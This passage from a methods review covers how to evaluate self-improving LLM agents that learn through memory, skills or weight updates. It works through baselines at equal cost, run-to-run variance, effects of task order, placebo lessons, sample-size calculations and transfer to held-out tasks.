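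The number of skills does not measure ability either, since a library can grow steadily just because the tasks are varied. On GAIA, a benchmark of practical research questions, the library grew from the same five skills to 41 after 100 training questions. It gained about one new skill for every three questions, much the same rate as on Humanity's Last Exam.

The other three systems also report gains. Agent Workflow Memory solved 35.5% of WebArena's tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that worked without human-written workflows. That earlier agent scored 15.0% when it received pages in the same format as Agent Workflow Memory, which is the fairer comparison. ReasoningBank added 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points on WebArena, depending on the model. ACE outperformed strong alternatives by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks.

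These gains depend heavily on the model that uses the memory. When Ouyang and colleagues ran Agent Workflow Memory with newer models, it raised the score by 3.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it by 0.9 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Repeated runs at equal cost are needed to confirm differences this small.

### Lessons written into weights

A note in memory helps only if the harness retrieves it and the model acts on it. Training can put the lesson into the model's weights instead. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reflection step to ordinary reinforcement learning. When an attempt fails, the model writes a revised prompt based on the feedback and tries again. If the second attempt goes well, training teaches the model to respond that way to the original prompt. The trained model therefore needs no reflection step when people use it.

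*Towards Effective Experiential Learning* (2026) makes the same transfer gradually. Early in training, the model gets a lot of help from a bank of stored experience. Training then reduces that help, so the model relies more and more on its weights. Meanwhile, as the model's attempts improve, they add better experience to the bank.

In both methods, the model is trained mainly to solve tasks. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) also trains the model to write good lessons. Its method, ACE-RL, uses the ACE design with a separate playbook for each task. The model makes four attempts at a task, writes two reflections on one of them, and proposes up to four edits to the playbook. It then makes a fresh attempt with each edited playbook, and the score of that attempt is the reward for the edit. Training compares edits based on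 the same reflection with each other, and does the same for reflections on the same attempt. A useful lesson can therefore earn a reward even when the attempt it came from failed.

Kim and colleagues compared ACE-RL with a model that had the same amount of training but learned only to solve tasks. Both ran in the ACE harness with three attempts per task. ACE-RL scored 0.99 against the other model's 0.82 on short programming problems, and 0.34 against 0.26 on repairs to real software. To separate the effect of better notes from that of better problem-solving, they also ran ACE-RL and discarded every playbook edit. Keeping the edits added 0.09 on the software repairs, with a standard error of 0.04, so the notes were helping. On the code-breaking game Mastermind, the benefit faded after the third attempt.

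*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* reports that its method produces stronger models than standard reinforcement learning does. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, however, the method did worse than a standard one on all four benchmarks. They trained each method only once, on small models, so the disagreement remains open.

SIA-W, described most fully in *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), changes both an agent's harness and its weights. A "Feedback-Agent" running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 studies the trajectories of a second agent, which runs on the open model gpt-oss-120b. The Feedback-Agent then either rewrites the second agent's harness or trains a small set of added weights, using a training algorithm it chooses. In the reported runs, it worked on the harness until progress stalled and then switched to training.

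One task was to match descriptions of Chinese criminal cases to 191 possible charges. Harness changes raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, and training raised it further to 70.1%. On another task, writing fast code for a graphics processor, harness changes reduced the running time to 12,483 microseconds and training reduced it to 1,017. Hebbar and colleagues conclude that training adds knowledge that no harness edit can provide.

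The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks from the numbers. In the third task, cleaning up noisy genetic data, the decisive addition after training was two lines of code that rounded the results to whole numbers and removed negative ones. A harness edit could easily have included those lines, though none of the attempted edits did. The trained system also had the training on top of everything the harness-only system had, so the comparison doesn't show what the same computing power would have achieved if used for more harness edits.

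Hebbar and colleagues also describe the training attempts on the legal task as scripts run against the test cases, so the 70.1% is not a score on held-out tasks. *SIA-W*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports smaller benefits from training, with a gain of 16 percentage points on the legal task instead of 20 and a 19% cut in running time instead of 92%.

### A table to fill in

The list has to cover the model weights and the harness, as well as the improver, evaluator, task supply and compute budget that drive the learning.

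In the table below, "agent" means the learning loop changes the part without a person stepping in, "people" means someone changes it during the test period, and "fixed" means it stays the same throughout.

| Part | Memento-Skills | ACE-RL | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Fixed | Agent, during training; fixed in testing | Agent |
| Memory | Agent: tips and success rates | Agent: one playbook per task | No separate store |
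| Tools and code | Agent: skills; the rest is fixed | Fixed | Agent |
| Improver | Fixed procedure that reads the changing tips and skills | Agent, during training; the training algorithm is fixed | Fixed: Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Evaluator | Fixed judge; the agent generates tests for its own skills | Fixed | Fixed |
| Task supply | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Compute budget | Fixed limit on retries | Fixed: eight attempts per task in each training step | Fixed number of steps; the agent decides how to use them |

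The improver row shows which systems could have become better at improving themselves. SIA changes more of the working agent than the other two systems, but its improver is a separate model that stays the same. Hebbar and colleagues leave training the improver's choices to future work, and say that such training would make the structure "genuinely recursive". ACE-RL does change its improver, because it updates the weights of the model that writes its lessons. The improver in Memento-Skills is fixed code that reads a changing memory, so only a test can show whether it gets better. Agents that rewrite their own improver, such as Hyperagents, would have "agent" in this row.

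Some rows can change together. ACE-RL uses the same weights to solve tasks, reflect and edit, so each training step changes both the agent and its improver. A higher score could come from either change. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues needed the run that discarded the edits.

Skills can also be hard to classify. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* distinguishes skills that act on the task from skills that act on the agent itself. A stored routine for gathering wood in Minecraft belongs under tools and code, while one for tidying the agent's own prompts belongs under the improver, even if both are saved in the same folder.

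None of the three columns contains "people", because these were short experiments. In a commercial product, people can change the agent while it is in use. If the booking assistant's success rate jumps in its second month, and the company that supplies the model released a new version that month, the jump may have nothing to do with the assistant's notes. The evaluator should ask for dated records of every change to the model, the prompts and the tools, and fill in a separate table for each period between changes.

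The compute budget can also grow without anyone deciding to raise it. An agent that loads its whole memory into every prompt uses more computation per task as the memory grows. Other systems use more computation by design. In one version of ReasoningBank, the agent makes five attempts at each task and compares them before writing its lessons. On the shopping tasks, this raised the success rate of a randomly chosen attempt from 49.7% to 53.0%, but required about five times as many attempts.

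A part of the system that stays fixed can become a problem as the agent improves. Liu and van der Schaar point out that a learning loop designed for a weak agent may not suit a stronger one. In particular, an agent's ability to solve tasks can outgrow its ability to check its own solutions, and the loop then stops producing useful lessons. An evaluator who sees progress level off should therefore examine the judge as well as the memory.

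### Does a frozen model limit what memory can add?

Many of these systems keep the most important part, the model itself, fixed. Kim and colleagues argue that this sets a ceiling, because the quality of the notes is "bounded by the frozen model" that writes them. The same model has to work out each lesson from a trajectory, put it into words, and later understand it and act on it.

Let $M$ be the frozen model, $m$ the contents of its memory, and $P_H(M, m)$ its performance on held-out tasks. Let $W$ be the set of memories that the agent could ever come to write. Then

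$$\max_{m \in W} P_H(M, m) \;\le\; \max_{m} P_H(M, m).$$

The right-hand side is the best score the model could reach with any notes, including notes from a far more capable author. The left-hand side is the best score it could reach with notes it wrote itself. The right-hand side is fixed as long as $M$ is frozen, so it is a ceiling, but it may be very high. For example, even a weak model could copy out the answers to the tasks if the notes contained them. In practice, the left-hand side is usually the limit that matters, and it depends on what can get into $W$.

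Some evidence suggests that weak models write poor notes. Kim and colleagues gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, eight attempts at each AppWorld task, with a playbook of notes that it edited between attempts. The model gained little from its own edits. It did better after training only on solving tasks, but eight attempts with the playbook still solved fewer tasks than eight independent attempts without one. When training also covered writing notes, the model kept improving from attempt to attempt in the same harness, so the harness had allowed for improvement that the frozen model couldn't achieve.

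The ceiling may not be low, because a note can contain something the model didn't know. The booking assistant, for example, could learn the limit on party size only from the restaurant's form. $W$ therefore depends on the environment as well as the model, and an agent that can run experiments, look things up and read error messages keeps finding new information to record.

Stored programs can also do work that the model does badly. In the harness phase of SIA's legal task, with the weights of gpt-oss-120b frozen, the Feedback-Agent built a conventional text classifier, a small statistical program that learns from labelled examples, and tuned it over several rounds. This second learned component was the main change behind the rise from 13.5% to 50.0%. A different and probably stronger model designed the classifier, so the example shows what a harness can add to a frozen model but doesn't show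 that the model could have added it by itself.

*Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) provides evidence that both sides can use. Its agent stored its own successful trajectories and retrieved relevant pieces of them as examples for new tasks. On ALFWorld, a text-based game about finding and moving household objects, the agent's success rate rose from 73% to 89%. This was a larger gain than replacing its model, GPT-4o mini, with the more capable GPT-4o produced on the same game.

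But the agent without stored examples would have done about as well with two or three attempts per task. This suggests that the examples mostly made the agent more reliable at things it could already do some of the time. That is to be expected when the memory holds only the agent's own successes, since the model had to be capable of each one before the agent could store it. Early successes can still help the agent reach harder ones, so the method isn't strictly limited to what the model could do at the start.

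*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves when a system that modifies itself keeps a standard guarantee from learning theory: given enough examples, it will very probably come close to the best predictor available to it, whatever the distribution of the data. The guarantee holds if and only if the whole family of predictors that the system could reach through its changes has bounded capacity. The paper measures capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a family can label in every possible way. This is a different limit from the one discussed here, so the theorem does not settle the matter.

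Wang, Dorchen and Jin's simplest example is a learner that fits curves to data and may make its curves more complicated whenever that improves the fit. Each step looks like progress, but without a cap the learner can eventually fit any set of points, including pure noise, and a good fit is no longer evidence that the curve will predict new points. They count retrieval memories among the changes that expand what a learner can fit, so their concern is that memory may add more than the evidence can support. This is almost the opposite of the ceiling argument, which holds that a frozen model limits what memory can add, and they don't prove that such a limit exists.

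Their framework shows that a frozen model and a short memory set only a loose limit on what an agent can learn. If the model gives yes-or-no answers without randomness and its memory holds $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, there are at most $V^L$ possible memories, so the VC dimension is at most $L \log_2 V$. With 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, this bound is about 16,600. In their analysis, the uncertainty in a measured error rate is roughly $\sqrt{K/n}$ for capacity $K$ and $n$ test cases, so reducing it to 0.1 at this capacity would take on the order of 1.7 million cases. The limit is therefore far too high to predict where an agent that has done a few hundred tasks will stop improving.

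Wang, Dorchen and Jin also propose a rule for accepting changes. A change must reduce the error on separate validation data by a set margin, and it must keep the system within a family of predictors whose capacity was capped in advance. Under this rule, each accepted change lowers the true error by at least $\tau$ with high probability, which limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 30%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, and $\tau$ is 2 percentage points, the system can accept at most ten changes. Their theorem assumes that cases arrive independently from a distribution that never changes. An agent that chooses its own tasks, or whose actions affect what it encounters next, violates that assumption.

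A frozen model limits how much an agent can improve, but the limit depends on what the agent lacks. Memory can help a lot when the agent is missing facts, or tools that it can write and check. If the agent can't tell why an attempt failed, more memory will help only when some of the notes improve its diagnoses. This second limitation matters more for recursive self-improvement, because the improver has to diagnose failures.

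An evaluator can test which limit applies by giving the frozen agent notes that a better author, such as a human expert or a stronger model, wrote from the same trajectories. If the agent scores much higher on held-out tasks than it does with its own notes, its note-writing was limiting it. If the score barely changes, it is more likely that the model can't use good notes or that the trajectories lacked the necessary information. WebArena results allow a rough comparison. An agent with 14 workflows written by human experts solved 33.0% of the tasks, while Agent Workflow Memory solved 35.5% with workflows of its own. The two agents also differed in other ways, but there is no sign that GPT-4's note-writing was the main obstacle.

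The ceiling also lasts only until people replace the model. Notes and code carry over, so a stronger model can start with everything the old one wrote. It may get more out of those notes than the old model could, and it can write better ones.

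## Setting a baseline: repeated runs, task order and equal cost

An agent's score can rise because of easier tasks, extra attempts, luck or a new model, even if its notes add nothing. For example, the booking assistant may have improved from 40% to 70% only because the later requests were simpler. To find out, an evaluator has to know how an assistant without notes would have done on the same requests.

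### What the learning agent has to beat

The basic comparison is between the learning agent and the same model in the same harness with no memory. Both agents get the same tasks, tools, step limit and grader. If the learning agent scores higher over enough runs, the model, the harness and task difficulty can't explain the difference.

Two variations help identify what improved the agent's results. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) adds an agent that receives its recent history as raw text. If it does as well as an agent that writes summaries of its lessons, the summaries added nothing beyond the raw record. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) takes AI research agents near the midpoint of a run and erases their findings so far, including comments left in the code. It then compares each agent's next solution with the one it produces when it keeps its findings. Both versions continue from the same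 code, so earlier luck can't favour either. Keeping the findings usually helped, but on some tasks it made the next solution worse.

Learning also uses computation, to write the lessons and to process the longer prompts. An agent without memory could use the same computation for longer attempts. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, on four of WebArena's websites, with three models and three runs each. They gave 10 steps per task to Agent Workflow Memory, ReasoningBank and Agent Skill Induction, which stores lessons as short Python functions. The agent without memory got 15 steps, and simple code removed duplicated text from its view of each page. With Gemini 3 Flash, it solved 44.8% of the tasks and used about 74,000 tokens per task. The learning agents solved 39.3% to 41.0% and used 83,000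 to 107,000 tokens. The agent without memory also came first with the other two models.

*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, objects that a step limit only roughly equalizes costs, and that the extra steps and tidier pages were introduced together. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent without memory did use slightly more tokens than two of its rivals. But the main finding barely depends on how closely costs match. With 10 steps and untidied pages, the agent without memory averaged about 41.4% with Gemini 3 Flash, already level with the best learning agent. A better objection, which Hajimiri and colleagues raise themselves, is that WebArena's tasks are mostly self-contained. Memory might be more useful where later tasks depend on information from earlier ones.

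An agent with memory can solve more tasks than one without it, even when the one without it gets more steps. In *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026), an agent with a fixed memory solved 51.8% of the tasks on the web benchmark WebVoyager within 15 steps. Without memory, it solved 36.3% within 15 steps and 50.5% within 60. These figures come from one attempt per task, and the step counts leave out the work of building the memory.

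That work belongs in the total. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) reports that its system used 4.9 million tokens on building a memory for one physics puzzle, and that two other memory systems used more than twice as many. It compares them with agents that build no memory by the cost of each solved task. If building the memory costs $C$ tokens, each later attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and the agent does $N$ tasks, the cost per solved task is

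$$\frac{C + Nc}{Np}.$$

Suppose building a memory takes 5 million tokens and raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 70%, and every attempt uses 50,000 tokens. The agent without memory uses an average of 100,000 tokens per solved task. Counting the tokens used to build the memory, the learning agent averages more than that until it has attempted 250 tasks, and less afterward.

The extra computation can also go into retries. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol without memory on four WebArena websites. The model succeeded in 64.3% of single attempts and solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. Song and colleagues conclude that a learning method should be accepted only if it beats direct retries under the same feedback. Their own method, Hippo, makes eight attempts at each task and compares them before writing a lesson. It averaged 71.8% per attempt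 on the same websites, slightly below the 73.6% reached with eight attempts and no memory.

But retries help only if the agent can tell which attempt succeeded. The booking assistant can see when a form rejects its input, and can easily try again. It gets no error message if it books the wrong evening, so an assistant that gets the date right the first time is much more useful than one that would have got it right within eight tries. The retrying agent should therefore get the same feedback as the learning agent, and neither should get more than it would in real use.

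A memory also makes the prompt longer and adds a heading that labels the text as useful experience, which could change the agent's behaviour whatever the lessons say. Medical trials deal with the same problem by giving some patients a placebo. The evaluator can do the same for an agent by keeping the heading and layout but replacing the lessons with irrelevant text, shuffled steps or meaningless symbols. If the agent does just as well with the replacement, any improvement didn't come from the content of the lessons.

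In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four memory systems by corrupting their lessons or replacing them with symbols or irrelevant statements, such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion." One of the systems, ReasoningBank, did better with its original lessons than with none on all four groups of WebArena tasks. But it scored about the same with the altered lessons as with the originals, and sometimes slightly higher.

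In G-Memory, a system in which several agents share a memory, stored trajectories mattered much more than summarized lessons. Replacing example trajectories with unrelated ones cut success on the household game ALFWorld from 78.4% to 47.8%, while replacing the lessons with symbols left success at 77.6%. The unrelated examples may have caused some of the large drop by misleading the agents, so a placebo test also needs a condition with no memory.

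Zhao and colleagues attribute the weak effect of lessons partly to vagueness. But a specific lesson can determine whether an agent succeeds. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, an agent without memory failed all eight attempts at each of four similar tasks on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Given a lesson warning that the invitation link on a project's front page leads only to documentation, the agent succeeded every time. The booking assistant's note about the group-bookings page is similarly specific, and replacing it with a remark about art would lower the score.

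### How much scores vary by chance

Two runs of the same agent on the same tasks rarely produce the same score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation for agents that fix bugs in real software. They combined three models with two harnesses and two randomness settings, then ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, producing 60,000 trajectories. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. A reported gain of two or three points may therefore be due to chance if each agent was run only once.

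Setting the model's temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most likely next token, did not remove the variation. Tiny differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic can change a word. In two runs on the same bug at this setting, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed in a phrase. One run then searched a single file and put the fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

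None of these agents had a memory. When an agent learns, a chance event early in a run can also change what it writes down, which affects every later task that uses the note. The spread between runs can become very large. In *MIRIX-2.0* (2026), one memory method's success rate on ALFWorld had a standard deviation of 14 points over three runs.

### The Salesforce re-evaluation

In August 2026, Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce published *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, which tested two of the best-known memory methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. They used three benchmarks: the 812 tasks of WebArena, the 910 of VisualWebArena, which also require understanding images, and 267 tasks from SCUBA, which covers customer-management software. GPT-5-mini both did the tasks and wrote the lessons. The researchers told it whether each attempt had really succeeded, so errors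 by an AI judge can't explain the results.

They made three complete runs in each condition. On WebArena and VisualWebArena, they also repeated the learning runs with the tasks in two shuffled orders. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

| Benchmark and task order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, default order | 54.8 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
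| WebArena, first shuffled order | | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, second shuffled order | | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, default order | 54.9 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| VisualWebArena, first shuffled order | | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| VisualWebArena, second shuffled order | | 52.9 | 56.4 |
| SCUBA, default order | 29.7 | 28.0 | 31.1 |

In the default task order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena, with a p-value of 0.23. If memory made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 23% of such experiments. Three further runs lowered the p-value to 0.07, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. Results also differed widely between websites. In the first three runs, ReasoningBank gained 7.0 points on the shopping tasks and lost 4.6 on the map tasks.

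Memory usually made scores vary more between runs. The three benchmarks have twelve groups of tasks in total, and testing two memory methods against the agent without memory on each group gives 24 comparisons. The standard deviation rose in 17 of them, and by more than half in 11 of those 17. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

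The evidence that memory increases variation is weaker than it looks from the count of 17 in 24, because a standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate and both methods are compared with the same baseline. On SCUBA's administrator tasks, for example, the three runs without memory happened to agree almost exactly, so the variation under both methods looked very large by comparison. When Ye and colleagues repeated the WebArena test with other models, ReasoningBank's results varied more than the baseline's in 7 of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With all three models, the variation was too large for a single run to be reliable, whether or not memory adds to it.

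Task order had a bigger effect. With the tasks shuffled, ReasoningBank did on average 4.5 points worse on WebArena than the agent with no memory, and Agent Workflow Memory did even worse. In the default order, the early tasks happen to be easy. On two of the three task sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory solved about 75% of the tasks at the start and fewer than 40% after the first 150. An agent that learns in this order probably starts by recording methods that work, but requests to the booking assistant won't arrive sorted from easy to hard.

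However, ReasoningBank did slightly better on VisualWebArena when the tasks were shuffled. Ye and colleagues used one set of scores for the agent without memory in every comparison, because that agent does each task independently. This is sound if the websites are reset before every task. If they aren't, shuffling could make the tasks harder for any agent, since some tasks create projects or change settings that later tasks depend on. Running the agent without memory in the shuffled orders as well would show whether this happened.

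The re-evaluation also shows that old baselines are poor ones, because a newer model and harness can match the gains an older agent made by learning. On the 684 WebArena tasks that Ouyang and colleagues had used, ReasoningBank with Gemini 2.5 Pro originally scored 53.9%, compared with 46.7% without memory. GPT-5-mini scored 55.3% on the same tasks with no memory, in a better harness.

Ye and colleagues suspect that these methods help less when the agent is already strong. Other results suggest that the quality of the lessons also matters. Song and colleagues ran both methods on WebArena with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol and gave them the correct answers to past tasks. The methods scored 64.0% and 64.4%, against 64.2% without memory. Hippo, which merges overlapping lessons and records when each one applies, scored 72.9% and raised the cost per task by about 12%. *MIRIX-2.0* also reports a gain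 for a recent model, GPT-6 Luna, from 31.9% to 37.4% on a simulated online shop.

### Lessons the agent could not use

Ye and colleagues read some of the lessons ReasoningBank had stored to find out what had gone wrong. Many were sensible in general but impossible to follow in a web browser. The agent could only click and type, but the instructions for writing lessons left that out, so the model kept recommending APIs, the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. Other lessons advised asking the user for confirmation, but no user was there to answer, so an agent that followed the advice could wait until its time ran out.

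Ambiguous tasks also caused trouble. One task was a request to see something that could help with teeth grinding. To pass, the agent had to find a mouth guard in the online shop, but it gave medical advice without opening the shop. It failed the task and stored a lesson about collecting a patient's details before offering guidance.

A lucky success best explains why the runs diverged. When the map website failed to load a route, the agent used the haversine formula to estimate the driving time from the straight-line distance. The task asked whether the drive took less than an hour, and the estimate gave the right answer. The agent stored this method and used it on later map tasks. The method entered memory at different times in different runs, and the earlier it did, the more often the agent retrieved it.

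To reduce the loss, Ye and colleagues gave the lesson-writing model each finished task's grading criteria and a record of failed clicks, and told it not to recommend APIs or user confirmation. Together, these changes raised ReasoningBank's score by 2.9 points in the first shuffled order and 1.1 in the second, which they calculated as recovering 31% of the loss. ReasoningBank still scored lower than the agent without memory in both orders. The changes also relied on grading criteria that few agents would have outside a benchmark.

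Poor specification accounts for the agent's bad lessons better than for the effect of task order, since the same omissions were present in the default order. Shuffling may move difficult tasks earlier, giving bad lessons more time to spread, but the experiments didn't test this. Ye and colleagues say that most of the loss remains unexplained.

### How many runs a comparison needs

An evaluator can estimate the number of runs in advance. Suppose the learning agent is truly better by $\Delta$ points, and the scores of the two agents vary from run to run with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The number of runs needed for each agent is

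$$n \ge \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{\Delta^2}.$$

Bjarnason and colleagues derive this formula assuming the two standard deviations are equal. The first $z$ sets the risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for the usual 5% level. The second sets the power, the chance of detecting a real gain, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the published standard deviations for the first three runs were 1.98 points without memory and 3.34 with ReasoningBank. Detecting a gain of 1.5 points would take

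$$n \ge \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(1.98^2 + 3.34^2)}{1.5^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 15.08}{2.25} \approx 52.5,$$

or 53 runs of each agent. Ye and colleagues made six in all, and most earlier papers made one.

Even 53 runs are probably too few. The best and worst of the first three GitLab runs without memory were 4.44 points apart, and any three scores that far apart have a sample standard deviation of at least 2.22. The published 1.98 would make sense if the calculation divided by the number of runs instead of by one less, which underestimates the spread when there are only three. Correcting both standard deviations raises the number of runs needed to about 79.

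The example combines a gain measured on all of WebArena with standard deviations measured on the GitLab tasks alone. On the GitLab tasks, ReasoningBank gained 5.4 points in the first three runs. Detecting a gain that size would take about 5 runs by the published figures, or 7 by the corrected ones.

A team that can't do dozens of runs can look only for large effects, because the number of runs needed falls with the square of the gain. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points for both agents, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a one-point gain takes 36 runs, a two-point gain takes 9 and a five-point gain takes 2. The team should choose the size of gain before seeing any results. If it chooses five points and finds nothing, it can report that a gain of that size is unlikely, but not that the agent failed to learn.

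A larger set of tasks also helps, because luck on different tasks partly cancels out. If the six groups of WebArena tasks vary independently, the corrected standard deviations for all 812 tasks are about 0.8 and 1.4 points, and detecting a 1.5-point gain takes about 10 runs of each agent. A full run without memory cost Ye and colleagues about $25, so 20 runs would cost roughly $500, plus whatever the memory adds. At the same price per task, 79 GitLab runs of each agent would cost nearly $900. The extra tasks should be varied, because one bad lesson can lower the score on every task similar to the one it came from.

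Giving both agents the same tasks and comparing their results task by task removes the chance that one agent scores higher because it got easier tasks. Suppose two agents attempt the same 180 tasks. The first alone succeeds on 20, the second alone succeeds on 10, and both succeed or both fail on the other 150. The first is ahead by 10 tasks, and the standard error of that difference is about $\sqrt{20 + 10} \approx 5.5$ tasks. If each agent had attempted its own random set of 180 tasks and succeeded on about half, the standard error would be about 9.5 tasks. Pairing won't reduce the 79 runs in the GitLab example, because every run there already used the same tasks.

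The calculation for paired tasks assumes that the result on one task doesn't affect the next, which is false while an agent is learning. To avoid this problem, the team can freeze the memory after the learning phase and then try each test task with and without it. These attempts can run in parallel, and if the test tasks are new, they also show whether the lessons transfer. But a hundred attempts with one frozen memory measure only how good that memory is. Another run might have stored the haversine trick on its first day or never found it, so the team still needs memories from several learning runs.

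## Testing whether the gain carries over to new tasks

Suppose the booking assistant beats the same assistant without notes, over enough runs and at equal cost, on the 150 requests it practised on. Its notes might still contain little more than the quirks of the 40 restaurants in those requests. The evaluator has to test it on held-out requests to find out whether it has learned anything about booking in general.

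### Dividing the tasks and freezing the agent

A transfer test needs three separate sets of tasks. The agent practises on the training tasks and learns from them. Its developers or the learning procedure use the selection tasks to choose which changes to keep and which version to use. The held-out tasks stay unused until those choices are final.

The selection tasks can't also serve as the final test, because the version that scores best on them, out of many, has usually had some luck. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, recorded scores on all three sets. GEPA, one of the methods they tested, repeatedly revises a prompt. It raised an agent's success rate at fixing software bugs from 35% to 45% on the selection tasks (two more bugs out of 20), but only from 17.5% to 20% on the held-out tasks (one more out of 40).

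Before the final test, the evaluator also has to freeze everything the agent has learned, including notes, skills, code and weights. Otherwise the agent keeps learning from the held-out tasks, and its score combines what it knew before the test with what it learned during it. A booking assistant that starts with empty notes might learn enough from the first 30 held-out requests to do well on the next 70, so a good score wouldn't show that earlier practice had helped. Freezing makes the test less like real use, in which these agents keep learning. A test with learning switched on is also worth running, but it measures how fast the agent adapts rather than how well its earlier lessons carry over.

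*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) points out that the kind of transfer a test measures depends on how the held-out tasks relate to the training tasks. Piao and colleagues' held-out spreadsheets are new but require the same kinds of operation as the training ones. Their held-out bugs come from software projects that the agent never practised on, and their held-out medical questions come from different specialties from the training questions. In GDPevo, a benchmark of business workflows, each training task contains some of a company's rules, and the held-out tasks combine those rules in ways the agent hasn't practised.

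### How much of the gain survives

Piao and colleagues tested five methods that keep rewriting a skill after each round of practice, and a sixth in which the model writes a skill once and never changes it. They ran each method on six benchmarks covering spreadsheets, clinical data, genetic data, software bugs, health questions and scientific graphics. Every method used the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, in the same agent.

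This produced 36 final scores for learned skills. In 21 cases, the skill improved the agent's performance on the training tasks. Five of those skills kept the whole gain on the held-out tasks, 13 kept part of it, and three kept none. Ten of the 36 held-out scores were lower than those of the agent with no skill.

To measure how much carried over, let $G_{\text{train}}$ and $G_{\text{test}}$ be a skill's gains over the agent with no skill, in percentage points, on the training and held-out tasks. Then

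$$\text{Retention} = G_{\text{test}} - G_{\text{train}}.$$

If a skill improved training performance, a retention of zero or more means its whole gain carried over to new tasks. A few published results illustrate this measure.

| Method and benchmark | Training score, without → with skill | Held-out score, without → with skill | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSkill, spreadsheets | 42.5 → 60.0 | 27.5 → 30.0 | −15.0 |
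| SkillOpt, spreadsheets | 42.5 → 67.5 | 27.5 → 40.0 | −12.5 |
| GEPA, spreadsheets | 42.5 → 47.5 | 27.5 → 20.0 | −12.5 |
| SkillGen, health questions | 27.8 → 34.6 | 23.9 → 30.8 | +0.1 |
| EvoSkill, clinical data | 42.5 → 45.0 | 58.8 → 64.7 | +3.4 |

Comparing gains over the agent with no skill corrects for differences in difficulty between sets of tasks. With EvoSkill's skill, the agent scored 60% on the training spreadsheets and 30% on the held-out ones, a drop of 30 points. With no skill, it dropped 15 points, so the held-out spreadsheets were harder. The other 15 points are the part of the gain that did not transfer.

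Retention alone isn't enough to choose a skill. SkillOpt and GEPA have the same retention on spreadsheets, but SkillOpt's skill raised the held-out score by 12.5 points and GEPA's lowered it by 7.5. A skill that changes nothing has a retention of zero, which is better than both methods' retention. An evaluator should therefore report the held-out gain first and use retention to judge how far to trust the training curve.

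Averaged over the 21 skills, the gain was 8.4 points on training tasks and 4.5 on held-out tasks, so slightly more than half of it carried over. Some loss was to be expected even from good skills, because the 21 include only skills whose training scores rose, and luck contributes to such rises. The exact division into five, 13 and three could also easily change, because each benchmark had between 17 and 40 held-out tasks and one task could move a score by as much as 5.9 points. EvoSkill's result on clinical data, which had the best retention of all, reflects one extra success on the training tasks and one on the held-out tasks.

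The loss also varied widely between benchmarks. The agent kept about a third of the average gain on spreadsheets but more than 90% on health questions, even though those questions came from medical specialties it hadn't practised on. This is plausibly because good habits for searching the literature apply in every specialty, while a spreadsheet skill can easily fill up with column names from the practice tasks.

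Piao and colleagues found this kind of detail when they read the skills that transferred badly. They call the problem skill overfitting: a method rewrites a skill to fix recent failures, and the agent then applies the new version to every future task. In one run, SkillOpt was revising a skill for writing programs that analyse clinical and genetic data. In the ninth round, it changed an instruction to create summary files "when required" so that the agent always had to create them. The training score rose by 5 points, but the held-out score fell by 5. An equally broad edit in the second round raised the held-out score by 10 points. It told the agent to check that all required files existed and had the right numbers of rows and columns. Unlike creating extra files, checking the output is useful on every task.

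An edit has to be run before anyone can tell whether it helps, because reading it is not enough. When Piao and colleagues asked a language model to judge finished skills from their text alone, its ranking agreed with the held-out results in 108 of 126 pairs, but it did much worse on single edits. It predicted that both of SkillOpt's edits would do harm, and over 45 edits its predictions correlated weakly with the real effect on spreadsheets and hardly at all on clinical and genetic data.

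### Learning how to write a skill

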